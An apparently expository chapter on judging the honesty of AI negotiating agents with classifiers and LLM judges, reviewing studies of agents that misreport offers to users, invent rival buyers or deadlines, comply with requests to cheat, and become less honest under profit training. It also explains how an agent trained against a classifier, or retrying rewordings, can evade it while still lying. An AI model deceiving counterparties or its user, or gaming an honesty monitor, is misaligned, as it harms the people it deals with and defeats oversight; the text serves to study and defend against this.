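Even fairly rare changes of verdict can matter if an agent can try again. Suppose a classifier blocks a seller's message and each rewording has an independent 7.5% chance of passing. The probability that at least one of ten rewordings passes is 1 − 0.925¹⁰, or about 54%. The real figure would probably be lower for the lie about the brakes, since clear cases are more stable, and could be higher for a false price limit, which is morally ambiguous. A builder can reduce the risk by limiting attempts, or by keeping the first verdict unless the content of the claim changes.

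### What the datasets leave out

Few of the examples used to build these models come from bargaining. ETHICS covers everyday events, roles and relationships. The questions in the Moral Integrity Corpus come from a general discussion forum, and the opening situations in ProsocialDialog come from ETHICS and two other collections about social norms and prejudice. Hiding one's true preferences to gain an advantage is often a small betrayal among friends and relatives, but both sides expect some of it in a negotiation. A buyer who asks for the seller's lowest price is not surprised when the seller declines to give it. A model that learned its norms from family life would probably judge a sale much as Shell's idealists do, even though nobody chose that standard.

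The filtering makes this worse. To get clear cases, Hendrycks and colleagues kept a Reddit story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed. If 60% of people would condemn lying about a price limit, a story about it would almost never qualify, while the lie about the brakes would. The dataset would then include the bargaining tactics that builders least need advice on and leave out the ones that people argue about.

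The models are also poor at recognising which cases are contested. Hendrycks and colleagues set aside about 1,000 Reddit stories that had split the voters, and tested whether models were less certain about them than about the clear ones. Given one story of each type, the best model was less certain about the contested one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a builder had people review only the messages such a model was uncertain about, move (b) would often go unreviewed.

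One part of ETHICS has a format that would suit negotiation. Workers named a role and wrote reasonable and unreasonable duties for it, such as a teacher's duty to give students feedback (reasonable) or to let them cheat (unreasonable). Negotiators could write similar examples for an agent that sells on someone's behalf. "I should tell the buyer my client's lowest price" would probably count as unreasonable, and "I should tell the buyer that the brake is cracked" as reasonable. If they wrote "I should say that another buyer is interested", they would also have to state whether that is true.

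## Language models as judges of negotiating agents

A language-model judge reads the negotiation messages directly, applies the builder's criteria and returns a label or a count. A model trained on described acts, by contrast, can judge a message only after someone has described it. The language-model judge's prompt sometimes also includes the agent's private instructions.

In an early test of language models as judges, *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 and other models to label messages from negotiations, including the campsite dialogues, without showing them any examples. On most of these tasks, GPT-4 did worse than a much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned. The models also had more trouble identifying tactics than simple acts such as proposing or disagreeing. GPT-4's estimates of how satisfied negotiators were with their deals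 correlated at only about 0.3 with the negotiators' own ratings. Language models have improved a great deal since then.

### What the judge receives

For the bicycle sale, a builder might ask the judge whether the seller misstated her limit, invented a rival offer, lied about the brakes or hid a defect. For each question the judge could answer "present", "absent" or "indeterminate" and quote the message that supports its answer. The correct answers depend on what else is in the prompt:

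| Move | Transcript only | Transcript and the agent's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| (b) false limit of $250 | indeterminate | present, because the instructions give $180 |
| (c) invented offer of $260 | indeterminate | present if the instructions rule out other buyers |
| (d) "the brakes are fine" | indeterminate | present if the instructions mention the crack |
| (e) silence about the brakes | indeterminate | present if the instructions mention the crack |

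A judge that has the instructions can distinguish the bluffing seller in move (b) from the honest one by comparing $250 with the limit in the prompt.

Move (c) is harder to judge because it requires evidence that no other offer was made. If the instructions say that nobody else has made an offer, the claim is false. If they don't mention other buyers, the agent may have invented the offer, or the seller may have received one by phone and told the agent in a message the judge doesn't have. The judge can then call the claim unsupported, which is enough reason to hold the message back but doesn't prove that the agent lied. In a laboratory game, the experimenters decide whether other buyers exist, so they can treat an unsupported claim as false.

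The buyer's judge has only the transcript, so it should answer "indeterminate" to all four questions. If its prompt allows only "ethical" and "unethical", it has to guess, and its output won't show that the answer is a guess.

### Counting faults in debt collection

Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EQ-Negotiator*, used a judge to support the claim that their system makes negotiation agents more ethical. The system helps a language model collect debts by identifying the debtor's emotion in each message and choosing an emotion for the creditor's reply. The creditor and the debtor, both played by language models, bargain over how many days the debtor has to pay. GPT-5 then counted four faults:

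- **Manipulative language:** expressions of surprise and pressure tactics.
- **False empathy:** sympathetic statements without a meaningful concession.
- **Rigid negotiation:** repeated offers, or changes of less than two days.
- **Psychological pressure:** gaslighting and coercive tactics.

The score for each fault is the average number of occurrences per negotiation:

X = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1(turn j of negotiation i shows the fault)

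where N is the number of negotiations and the function 1(…) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The table gives these scores, with a rough rate per round in brackets. The rates are the scores divided by the average length of the negotiations with sad, fearful, angry and disgusted debtors, the settings that the ethical analysis covered.

| Fault | DeepSeek-7B alone | DeepSeek-7B with the system | GPT-4o-mini alone | GPT-4o-mini with the system |
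|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative language | 1.25 (0.12) | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.07) | 0.35 (0.06) |
| False empathy | 1.60 (0.16) | 1.20 (0.17) | 0.75 (0.11) | 0.65 (0.11) |
| Rigid negotiation | 2.25 (0.22) | 1.60 (0.22) | 0.90 (0.13) | 0.80 (0.13) |
| Psychological pressure | 1.00 (0.10) | 0.85 (0.12) | 0.35 (0.05) | 0.20 (0.03) |

Long and colleagues conclude that the system reduces unethical behaviour, especially in the smaller model, citing the 29% fall in rigid negotiation. But shorter negotiations have fewer turns in which a fault can occur, and DeepSeek-7B's negotiations were 28% shorter with the system, averaging 7.2 rounds instead of 10.0. Per round, the model was as rigid as before and applied slightly more psychological pressure. These rates are approximate because the lengths varied widely, but they suggest that the system mainly shortened the small model's negotiations rather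 than improving its conduct. A debtor may well still prefer a shorter negotiation with fewer unpleasant messages.

Repeating an offer is also probably not an ethical fault, since none of the eight standards applied to the bicycle sale requires a party to keep making concessions. A seller who cannot go below $250 and truthfully says so four times would score as rigid, but the seller who lies about her limit and later accepts $190 would not.

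The metric is easier to defend in debt collection, where the creditor has power over someone in difficulty. A creditor that has already decided not to concede could wear the debtor down by keeping them talking. The wrong would then be pretending to negotiate, which a count of small changes does not measure. A repeated offer is more simply interpreted as a failure of performance, because the creditor's prompt instructs the agent to move closer to the debtor's position in every reply. A short program could also find such repetitions without GPT-5, by subtracting one number of days from another.

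The definition of false empathy has a similar problem, because it depends on concessions instead of sincerity. Under this definition, a collector who is sorry to hear about an illness but has no authority to extend the deadline would be showing false empathy, while a program that chooses sympathy because a payoff table ranks it highest, and then grants three more days, would not. EQ-Negotiator chooses emotions in much this way, and its options include surprise, which the judge counts as manipulative.

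Long and colleagues ran the analysis on five different sets of negotiations and averaged the results. Averaging reduces the effect of chance differences between negotiations, but it doesn't test whether GPT-5 would produce the same counts if it judged the same transcript twice. They don't provide the prompt for this judge or report any comparison with human labels.

### Agents whose users are present

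Pan, Lyu and colleagues (October 2026) used a judge more carefully in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. They tested whether an agent behaves differently when the person it represents is available during the negotiation. Without a user, the agent had the person's preferences in its prompt and negotiated alone. With a user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, it had to ask for those preferences, could consult the user privately at any time, and needed the user's consent to the final deal. In two further conditions, the user was partly or wholly passive, answering every later question with "I'll leave it to you".

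The main comparison covered 11,200 negotiations by eight models in seven games. One game is the sale of a road bike listed at $800, in which the seller refuses anything below $650 and the buyer can stretch to $750. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the messages between the agents and those between agent and user, together with the record of offers. It looked for six kinds of misconduct, which Pan and colleagues call misaligned behaviour:

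| Misconduct | Example | No user | With user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting to the user | reports an offer of $52 when it was $48 | – | 13.0% |
| Claiming an action not taken | says it has sent a counteroffer | – | 3.3% |
| Unsupported urgency towards the user | invents a two-minute deadline | – | 2.5% |
| Misstating the negotiation to the other party | says an offer rose by $1,000 when it rose by $200 | 1.7% | 3.6% |
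| Unsupported urgency towards the other party | threatens to turn to buyers who don't exist | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Terms outside the negotiation | promises follow-on work | 0.7% | 1.1% |

Overall, 14.3% of agents with a user misled or pressured that user at least once. Misconduct towards the other party rose from 2.6% to 5.5%. Payouts rose by 13.7%, but misconduct did not explain the gain, because agents that misbehaved earned no more than agents that didn't. When the user was completely passive, the gain disappeared (−0.3%), but 8.6% of agents still misbehaved towards the user and 3.7% towards the other party.

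Pan and colleagues also checked whether longer negotiations explained the result, a check that was needed for the debt-collection counts. Agents with a user were 2.9 percentage points more likely to wrong the other party than agents without one. Controlling for the number of turns reduced the difference to 2.0 points, so length accounted for about a third of the original difference.

The table's example of unsupported urgency resembles move (c), because the agent refers to buyers who do not exist. Move (b) corresponds to a tactic that Pan and colleagues call preference hardening, in which an agent presents its user's flexible preference as a fixed limit. One user described a figure as a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Preference hardening rose from 2.9% of negotiations to 17.4% when a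 user was present, but the researchers left it out of the misconduct rates because it can be a legitimate tactic.

An idealist would include it. With a user, the rate of misconduct towards the other party would then rise from the published 5.5% to at least 17%, even if the judge's labels stayed the same.

Most of the misconduct towards the other party consisted of false statements about the negotiation itself, which could be mistakes. But in one negotiation, an agent warned that both sides would get nothing unless they closed the gap quickly, although 30 of the 40 turns remained and its private reasoning showed that it had taken this into account. The researchers removed private reasoning from the transcripts before the judge saw them, so their figures count false or unsupported claims without separating lies from mistakes. Removing it also lets the method work on agents whose reasoning is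 hidden, and prevents an agent from influencing the verdict with an excuse in its private reasoning.

The user's consent offered little protection because agents often misled the user when reporting the deal. In a smaller test with four of the models, removing the consent step reduced misconduct towards the user from 13.4% to 4.3%, presumably because the agent had one fewer report in which to mislead the user. Showing the user the negotiation did not reduce misconduct (13.9%).

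To choose the judge, one of the researchers labelled 229 turns from 20 negotiations. GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 of 0.898 on single turns and 0.839 on whole negotiations. The three other candidates, all from the same developer, reached at most 0.463 and 0.578, so one judge's results are a poor guide to another's, even within a model family. The test is small for such rare misconduct. Twenty negotiations contain 40 agents, and even if Sol had made no false alarms, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%, which is more than the 5.5% it reported for misconduct towards the other party. The comparison between conditions is more reliable than the rates themselves because the same judge labelled both conditions, although negotiations with a user also gave it more messages to misread.

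### Three model annotators for manipulative replies

Some researchers use several judges to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots for dark patterns, a web design term for features that manipulate users. They wrote 660 prompts to provoke six kinds of behaviour and sent them to 14 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each labelled all 9,240 replies, and human specialists in dark patterns reviewed the samples.

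| Dark pattern | What the annotators looked for | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | changes the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it | 79% |
| User retention | tries to build a friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | produces harmful content on request | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | suggests that it is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | favours its developer's products | 29% |
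| Sycophancy | is even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The models averaged 48%, with a range of 30% to 61%. These figures are not base rates for ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to provoke the behaviour, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Two of the categories, anthropomorphism and sneaking, also occur in bargaining. The *Project Deal* agent that blamed a late reply on moving house would probably count as anthropomorphic. Sneaking resembles an agent misreporting an offer to its user. Brand bias is a fault in a chatbot that users consult for advice, but a buyer expects a seller's agent to favour the seller's goods, so an annotator that applied this category to bargaining would flag acceptable conduct. Harmful generation has little to do with manipulating the user, who asked for the content.

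To test for favouritism, Kran and colleagues compared the scores each annotator gave its own model family with the scores the other two gave that family. The annotators mostly agreed on how the families compared, but they report an exception on brand bias, where the Gemini annotator scored Gemini models more leniently than the other two did. Using three annotators revealed this difference, but it would not reveal an error that all three shared, as with the five neural networks that all lacked the same fact.

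### Labels fixed by known facts

Experimenters sometimes don't need a judge because they can compare what an agent reports with what happened. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, a series of 13 experiments published in *Nature*. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting ten sixes, a total of 60, paid the most. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so a reported total of 60 was false.

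In the first experiment 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways. The share who chose honesty depended heavily on the method:

| How people reported | Share choosing honesty |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each roll | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
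| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which delegation was optional, had similar results. Köbis and colleagues think the dial makes cheating easier because people can ask for profit without specifying a lie. A seller who tells her agent to "get the best price" is in much the same position, though the experiments did not include bargaining.

People then wrote instructions in ordinary language for human and machine agents. When the instructions asked for full cheating in the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases, and Llama 3.3 in 79%. In a second task, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and the machines complied with about 60% of requests for full cheating. Human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks, even though they were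 paid to follow instructions. An explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message was the most effective remedy. General reminders about fairness worked less well. Newer models may respond differently.

Labelling the instructions was harder than labelling the reports, because an instruction such as "do your best for me" has no die roll to compare it with. The researchers collected labels from the people who wrote the instructions, from GPT-4 and from human raters. The figures for full cheating below are the totals minus partial cheating:

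| Who labelled the instructions | Partial cheating | Full cheating | Total dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people who wrote them | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 8% | 18% | 26% |
| Human raters | 25% | 15% | 40% |

Nearly all the disagreement concerns partial cheating, where the wording is more likely to be vague. GPT-4's total is close to the writers' own, but the two could still have labelled different instructions as dishonest. The writers also had a reason to understate their dishonesty, so we can't tell from these figures whether GPT-4 or the human raters understood the vague instructions better. The die-roll reports did not have this problem because they could be checked against the actual roll, but that check shows only whether a report is false. A participant who accidentally typed a five instead of a four would count as a partial cheat.

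The same design would suit move (c). An experimenter could give half the sellers' agents a real offer of $260, give the other half none, and compare each claim about a rival with what the agent had received. A language model would still have to find the claims in the chat, but it would not have to judge whether they were true. This works only for facts the experimenter fixed in advance. If an agent claimed that a mechanic had just checked the brakes, the experimenter might have no record to check the claim against.

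### Agreement with people

When there are no known facts to check a judge's verdicts against, researchers usually compare them with people's verdicts. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early result by Zheng and co-authors, in which strong judges agreed with human preferences about general chat over 80% of the time. But agreement varies with the task, and an agreement rate means little without knowing how often people agree with each other.

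In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge that chose the better of two arguments agreed with the majority of human participants 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time. Matching a majority is easier than matching one person, and the models that Machidon and colleagues tested on short moral cases had the same advantage. If two people agree 56% of the time on a question with two answers, each sides with the general majority at most about 67% of the time. The judge was therefore slightly better than a typical participant at predicting the majority, on a question where agreement between people was close to chance. Its agreement with people about a false price limit might be similar.

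*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) gives the same explanation for its own results. Its judge rated how technical and how helpful some answers were, and these ratings correlated with averaged human scores at 0.557 and 0.423, respectively. Both figures were higher than the agreement between individual annotators. A fairer test would measure how well the judge and one annotator each agree with the same panel, excluding that annotator's own scores from the panel.

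A judge's agreement with people is also meaningless if they answer without really having a view, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues. Someone who has never thought about bargaining might call the false limit "misleading" when the question contains that word and "normal" when the question is about haggling. Before using such labels to validate a judge, a builder could ask some annotators the question in both forms. If their answers change with the wording, the labels aren't a stable standard.

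Repeating a judge's run is a poor substitute for comparing its scores with people's, because a judge that always mistakes bluntness for coercion would be perfectly consistent. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes an experiment in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

### The wording of the criteria

Adding one sentence to the prompt can noticeably change a judge's labels. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), a study of software usability, GPT-5.4 was too generous and had a false positive rate of 0.43. Adding a sentence that encouraged it to be conservative raised its kappa with the majority of human annotators from 0.40 to 0.48. Switching to GPT-5.5 gave a kappa of 0.591. This was still below the average of 0.724 between pairs of human experts, even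 though the majority is easier to agree with than a single expert.

Instructing a language model to be conservative when judging misconduct works like raising a threshold, but the builder cannot control the effect as precisely as with a cut-off on a calibrated probability. The builder can only find out how much the instruction changes the model's judgments by measuring precision and recall again. If the builder tries twenty instructions and keeps the one that scores best, the final measurement needs labelled negotiations that were not used to choose the instruction.

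The definition of each fault matters at least as much. If a seller truthfully says that another buyer is coming at six o'clock, a judge looking for "pressure tactics" could reasonably flag the message. Pan and colleagues told their judge to count urgency as a fault only when the rules, the user's instructions and earlier messages did not support it, so the judge mostly has to check the message against those sources. The four definitions in *EQ-Negotiator* leave more to the judge's discretion, except for the two-day limit on changes.

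### Favour towards familiar text

Judges can recognise text they generated and tend to rate it more highly. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links this preference to how familiar the text is, as well as to the model family that produced it. *PromptOps* (2026) states that style can also influence a rating independently of quality, and that choosing a more capable judge does not remove such biases. In a negotiation, a judge might therefore treat a polished message from a chatbot more leniently than a clumsy one from a person, even if both contain the same lie.

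GPT-5 judged GPT-4o-mini more favourably than DeepSeek-7B in the debt-collection study, and without a second judge it is impossible to tell how much of the difference was favouritism. The user-presence study, which also used a GPT model as judge, allows a rough check. The judge found misconduct towards the user in 1.6% of negotiations by GPT-5.6 Terra and 50.0% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. If Terra had misbehaved as often as Haiku, the judge would have had to miss about 97% of its misconduct. DeepSeek V4 Flash, from another developer, also had a low rate of 5.1%. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference between Terra and Haiku, but it could easily affect a closer comparison, such as DeepSeek's 5.1% with the 3.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

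Another result from Pan and colleagues is some evidence against strong favouritism. To choose a model to play the user, they had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 score how well candidates followed the role, and both judges scored the two GPT candidates above the two Claude ones. But following a role is easier to assess than honesty, and almost all the reported scores for the GPT candidates were near the maximum of 5.

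*Who Judges Matters* (2026) recommends using balanced panels of judges and reporting how the results change with the panel's members. A panel costs more than a single judge, but a builder could start by having a Claude judge and a DeepSeek judge relabel a sample of a few hundred negotiations. A person could then check the record of offers wherever their labels differed from Sol's, which could settle most of the disagreements about misreporting.

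## What an agent does with the verdict

A verdict on a message has an effect only when another part of the system acts on it. The agent's software can alert a person, stop or rewrite the message, count the verdict against a move when ranking its options, or turn the verdict into a reward or penalty in training. A classifier that is good enough for alerts may be a poor basis for training, because the harm its errors do depends on how the system uses its verdicts.

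### Alerts

An alert leaves the decision to a person, so a false alarm mainly wastes that person's time. Suppose the classifier that flagged 1,400 of 10,000 messages sent an alert for each one, and each alert took two minutes to check. The 950 false alarms would take about 32 hours. The negotiation also stops while the agent waits for a decision, and a buyer who is talking to three sellers may not wait. After a miss, the message goes out as it would have without a classifier. The buyer may be slightly worse off than without one if the principal has stopped reading the chat and relies on the alerts to catch problems.

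The customer-service system alerts the representative after the customer has read the reply. In a sale, a late alert is still useful if it comes before payment, because the seller can write again to disclose a defect, such as a cracked brake.

It also matters who gets the alert. The principals whom Mell and colleagues surveyed rated misrepresentation only a little below the middle of the scale, so a fair number would presumably tell the agent to go ahead despite an alert about the false limit. An alert to the principal mostly prevents statements the principal didn't want. A marketplace that wanted to protect buyers would have to send some alerts to its own staff.

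### Blocks and rewrites

Blocking a message is faster, but no one corrects the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a seller's limit is $250 and the buyer would pay up to $270, but the classifier blocks "I can't go below $250". The buyer offers $240, gets a refusal with no explanation and gives up. They lose a deal that would have left them $20 better off in total, so the false alarm hurts the buyer as well as the seller. When the classifier misses a lie, the lie reaches the buyer and no one reviews it.

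False alarms on hard but honest bargaining could be expensive. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compares several language models as sellers. OpenAI's o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost, while the other models opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs, and o3 won a large share of the surplus while still reaching agreement often. The models differ in other ways, so the opening offer may not explain all of this. Still, a filter that treated high opening offers as misconduct would probably cost the principal money without preventing any lies to the buyer.

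After a block, the agent usually has to say something else, and the replacement can be nearly as bad. If the software deletes "the brakes are fine", the agent says nothing about the brakes, which is move (e). If it softens "someone else has offered $260" to "I expect a lot of interest", the buyer may draw the same false conclusion from a sentence that is harder to call a lie. The false limit is easier to repair, because "I'm hoping to get $250" is true and keeps most of the bargaining position. The only good rewrite of the brake claim discloses the crack, so the program that writes it needs the seller's records as well as the original sentence.

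### Ranking the options

An agent can also take the classifier's estimate into account before it chooses a move. It gives each option a score

score = G − λp

where G is the expected gain in dollars, p is the estimated probability that the move is unethical, and λ is a weight that the builder sets. The agent then picks the option with the highest score. The 2009 seller agent did something simpler, rejecting any action that had scored as unethical before.

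The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the false limit (b) has an expected gain of $20 and a p of 0.30, the invented offer (c) has a gain of $35 and a p of 0.62, and the lie about the brakes (d) has a gain of $50 and a p of 0.95. The agent can also make none of these claims, for a gain of $0 and a p of 0.

| Weight λ | (b) false limit | (c) invented offer | (d) "brakes are fine" | Choice |
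|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.00 | 35.00 | 50.00 | (d) |
| 45 | 6.50 | 7.10 | 7.25 | (d) |
| 46 | 6.20 | 6.48 | 6.30 | (c) |
| 48 | 5.60 | 5.24 | 4.40 | (b) |
| 70 | −1.00 | −8.40 | −16.50 | none of them |

When the weight rises from 45 to 48, the agent switches from the most dangerous lie in the sale, about the bicycle's cracked brake, to the mildest bluff, about its own limit. A builder who tested the agent only at 48 would see no sign that a slightly lower weight would make it tell the more dangerous lie.

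The weight is the number of dollars subtracted from the score of a move that is certainly unethical. With any finite weight, the agent will lie if the gain is large enough. If the item were a car and every gain were ten times as large, the lie about the brakes would score 500 − 66.5 = 433.5 at a weight of 70, and the agent would tell it. A builder can scale the weight with the value of the goods, but it makes more sense to set it by topic, as with thresholds, or to ban false claims about safety outright.

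Errors in p also change the agent's choice. If the classifier gave the lie about the brakes 0.60 because the sentence sounds ordinary, the lie would score 21.2 at a weight of 48, easily the highest of the options. A false alarm can make the agent withhold a true statement. An honest seller who really has a $260 offer gets the same 0.62 for the same sentence, so at a weight of 70 her agent doesn't mention the offer and she loses an expected $35.

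### A moral classifier plays text adventures

Researchers tested this kind of ranking in games before anyone applied it to bargaining language models. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) used 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command. Annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and rated the severity of morally significant actions from 1 to 3. Theft, for example, is rated 2, and attempted theft 1.

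The agent, called CALM, used the language model GPT-2 to propose actions and then learned by trial and error to estimate Q, the future points each action would bring. The artificial conscience was a RoBERTa model trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS. It read each proposed action as a sentence beginning with "I" and returned a score f for how immoral the action was. The agent then chose by

Q′ = Q − γ if f > τ, and Q′ = Q otherwise

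with γ set to 10, which was high enough to amount to a ban on anything above the threshold τ. The classifier had only the action and not the scene, so it would give "I take the wallet" the same score whether the wallet belonged to the player or to someone else.

| Method | Immorality per episode | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty proportional to f | 2.42 | 3.08% |
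| Fixed penalty in the training reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Near-ban above the threshold | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Near-ban based on the annotators' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The near-ban reduced immorality by 39% with almost no loss of points. Hendrycks and colleagues give the reduction as 64% in one passage, but their averages contradict that figure. About half of the 39% reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and in three of the 25 games the agent behaved worse with the classifier than without it. The proportional penalty did worse on both immorality and points. The researchers attribute this to noise, since a proportional penalty also subtracts a little from harmless actions to which the classifier gives a small probability of being immoral.

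The paper concludes that a conscience need not reduce performance, but these agents won less than 4% of the available points, so they made little progress in the games. Expert walkthroughs that finish the games have an immorality score of 14.12, even though their writers avoided most needless harm, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions in the walkthroughs are immoral. A better player would have faced the conflict between points and morals much more often.

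### MACHIAVELLI

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023 made that conflict harder to avoid. It has 134 text games in which the player picks from a list of actions, with labels for deception, manipulation, stealing and other violations. In Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, the test covers ten of the games. The researchers reran the benchmark's original agents, including one trained with an artificial conscience, and added a method that needs no retraining. It mixes two sets of probabilities for choosing each action:

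π(a) = (1 − α)P₁(a) + αP₂(a)

P₁ comes from an agent trained only to win points, and P₂ from a classifier that favours actions without a given violation. At α = 0 the trained agent has full control, and at α = 1 the classifier does. The violation figures below are scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points won | All violations | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
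| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 | 142 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.7% | 106 | 98 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6% | 100 | 79 |
| Mixed, α = 1 | 11.9% | 95 | 65 |
| Chooses by the true labels | 13.1% | 82 | 34 |

In the mixed rows and the last row, each agent avoided one kind of violation. The deception column shows results for the agents that avoided deception, and the column for all violations shows the average across the agents.

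Mujtaba and colleagues present their method as the better one, and it did reduce deception further. But the agent trained with a conscience cut total violations by nearly as much and kept 93% of the points, while the mixed agent at α = 0.5 kept about half. Most of the lost points seem to have come from overriding a trained agent at all, not simply from making it behave better. When the researchers reversed the classifier so that it favoured violations, an agent with α = 0.2 won 19.3% of the points, compared with 19.2% when the classifier discouraged them.

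The classifiers averaged 88.8% accuracy and 89.6% recall, but only 24.4% F1, because violations were rare and false alarms common. For deception, the published recall and F1 imply that about 29% of the flags were correct. The researchers accept the false alarms because in a game they only make the agent more cautious. In a sale, the other 71% of flags would give the agent a reason to withhold honest messages.

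Avoiding one violation sometimes led to another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. Similarly, a seller's agent that avoids false claims about the brakes could start to say nothing about them.

### Training for profit

In training, the classifier's verdict becomes part of the reward, so its errors affect what the agent learns. An agent wrongly penalized for an honest tactic learns to avoid it in every later negotiation, and one whose lie goes undetected learns that the lie works.

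Recent experiments with bargaining language models have mostly rewarded profit and then measured honesty. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of models haggle over groceries for up to six rounds. In each round both sides named a price and sent a message, and if the buyer's price was at least the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. In some negotiations one side knew both reservation prices and the other knew only its own. GPT-5.2, which was given both reservation prices, rated the informed side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even at its own expense). A score of 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading.

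Before extra training, the five models averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 when they were the better-informed side, so they mostly misled their partners without quite lying. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a fair price. The informed side still got only 28% to 42% of the surplus, because it tended to give in to the ambitious demands of a partner that knew less.

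Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that training on profit made the agents better at getting good deals but also less honest. Training buyer and seller together favoured sellers and reduced the total gain compared with the untrained models. Every deal in this game creates the full surplus, so the total can fall only if more negotiations end without a deal.

The dishonesty did not necessarily produce the profit. *PieArena* (2026) found that models that lied more than their opponents took a larger share of the value, by 3.23 percentage points for each unit of difference in lie rate. If one unit is the difference between never lying and always lying, the gap between Grok 4's lie rate (11.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro's (39.9%) corresponds to less than one percentage point of the value. Grok 4 also got competitive results despite lying comparatively little. In Pan and colleagues' negotiations, agents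 that misbehaved earned no more than the rest.

None of these experiments measures what a negotiator loses when it is trained or prompted to be honest. The existing results suggest that an ordinary model might lose very little, though a model that had learned to profit from misleading people could lose more. Prompting alone may not make an agent honest. In the die-roll experiments, an explicit ban on misreporting worked best, but in Mujtaba and colleagues' games, a Llama 2 agent had a deception score of 108 with a prompt that included "do not lie" and 107 without it. That model was small and old even in 2025, and it played about as well as the random agent, so a current model may well follow the instruction better.

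### Optimising against a classifier

Adding a classifier to the reward seems an obvious way to train for profit and honesty together. The difficulty is that training searches for whatever scores well, including the classifier's mistakes. If p is the true probability that a move is unethical and the classifier's estimate is p + e, the agent maximises

G − λ(p + e) = (G − λp) − λe

The expression in brackets is what the builder wanted. The last term raises the score of any move the classifier underrates, where e is negative. The harder the agent searches and the more wordings it can try, the more its choices depend on that term.

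Suppose a seller's agent has no rival offer and loses $50 in reward each time the classifier flags a message. The figures are again invented:

| Message | Expected gain | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone else has offered $260" | $35 | 0.9 | −$10 |
| "I've had a lot of interest at around $260" | $30 | 0.2 | $20 |
| no mention of other buyers | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training will settle on the second message. Every chat will still contain a false claim about other buyers, but if the agent used to send the first message every time, the flag rate will drop from 90% to 20%. The builder may then wrongly conclude that training has removed most of the misconduct. This can happen without the agent intending to fool the classifier, because training strengthens whatever earned more reward.

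The penalty would have to exceed $150 to make the vague version unprofitable. But the classifier flags an honest seller with a real $260 offer just as often. Even with the $50 penalty, her agent gets an average reward of −$10 for truthfully mentioning the offer, so training would teach it to stop mentioning it or to be vague as well.

The same effect appears in a milder form in the games, where there was no search for wordings. Under the near-ban, immorality in the Infocom games was 1.90 with the classifier and 0.13 with the annotators' labels in its place. Most of the remaining harm must therefore have come from actions that the classifier failed to flag.

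A builder can make the classifier harder to evade by checking the agent's claims against its records, because a false claim of a rival offer fails that check however it is worded. It also helps to keep a second classifier, or a sample of chats for human labelling, out of the training. If the flag rate falls but misconduct in that sample doesn't, the agent has learned to avoid the classifier. Labelling the messages it missed and retraining it on them closes that gap, though the agent can then find another.

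### Robots that negotiate over ethics

In *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025), two robots that need the same thing, such as a lift or a narrow corridor, negotiate who goes first based on their users' moral preferences, without labelling any act right or wrong. They always follow the law and the rules of the place, and negotiate only about what those leave open.

Each user grades a list of dispositions, such as giving precedence to elderly people, with separate grades for an airport and a hospital. Each user also records which conditions apply to them. A robot's offer consists of the task it wants to do and some of its user's conditions. The receiving robot computes

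U = impact of the sender's disclosed conditions − impact of its own user's conditions

with its own user's grades for both terms, and gives way if U is above zero. Otherwise it makes a counteroffer. Each new offer discloses one more condition, so the robots reveal no more about their users than they need to.

In the main example, Alice has an injured leg and Bob is elderly and late for his flight. Only one of them fits in the airport lift:

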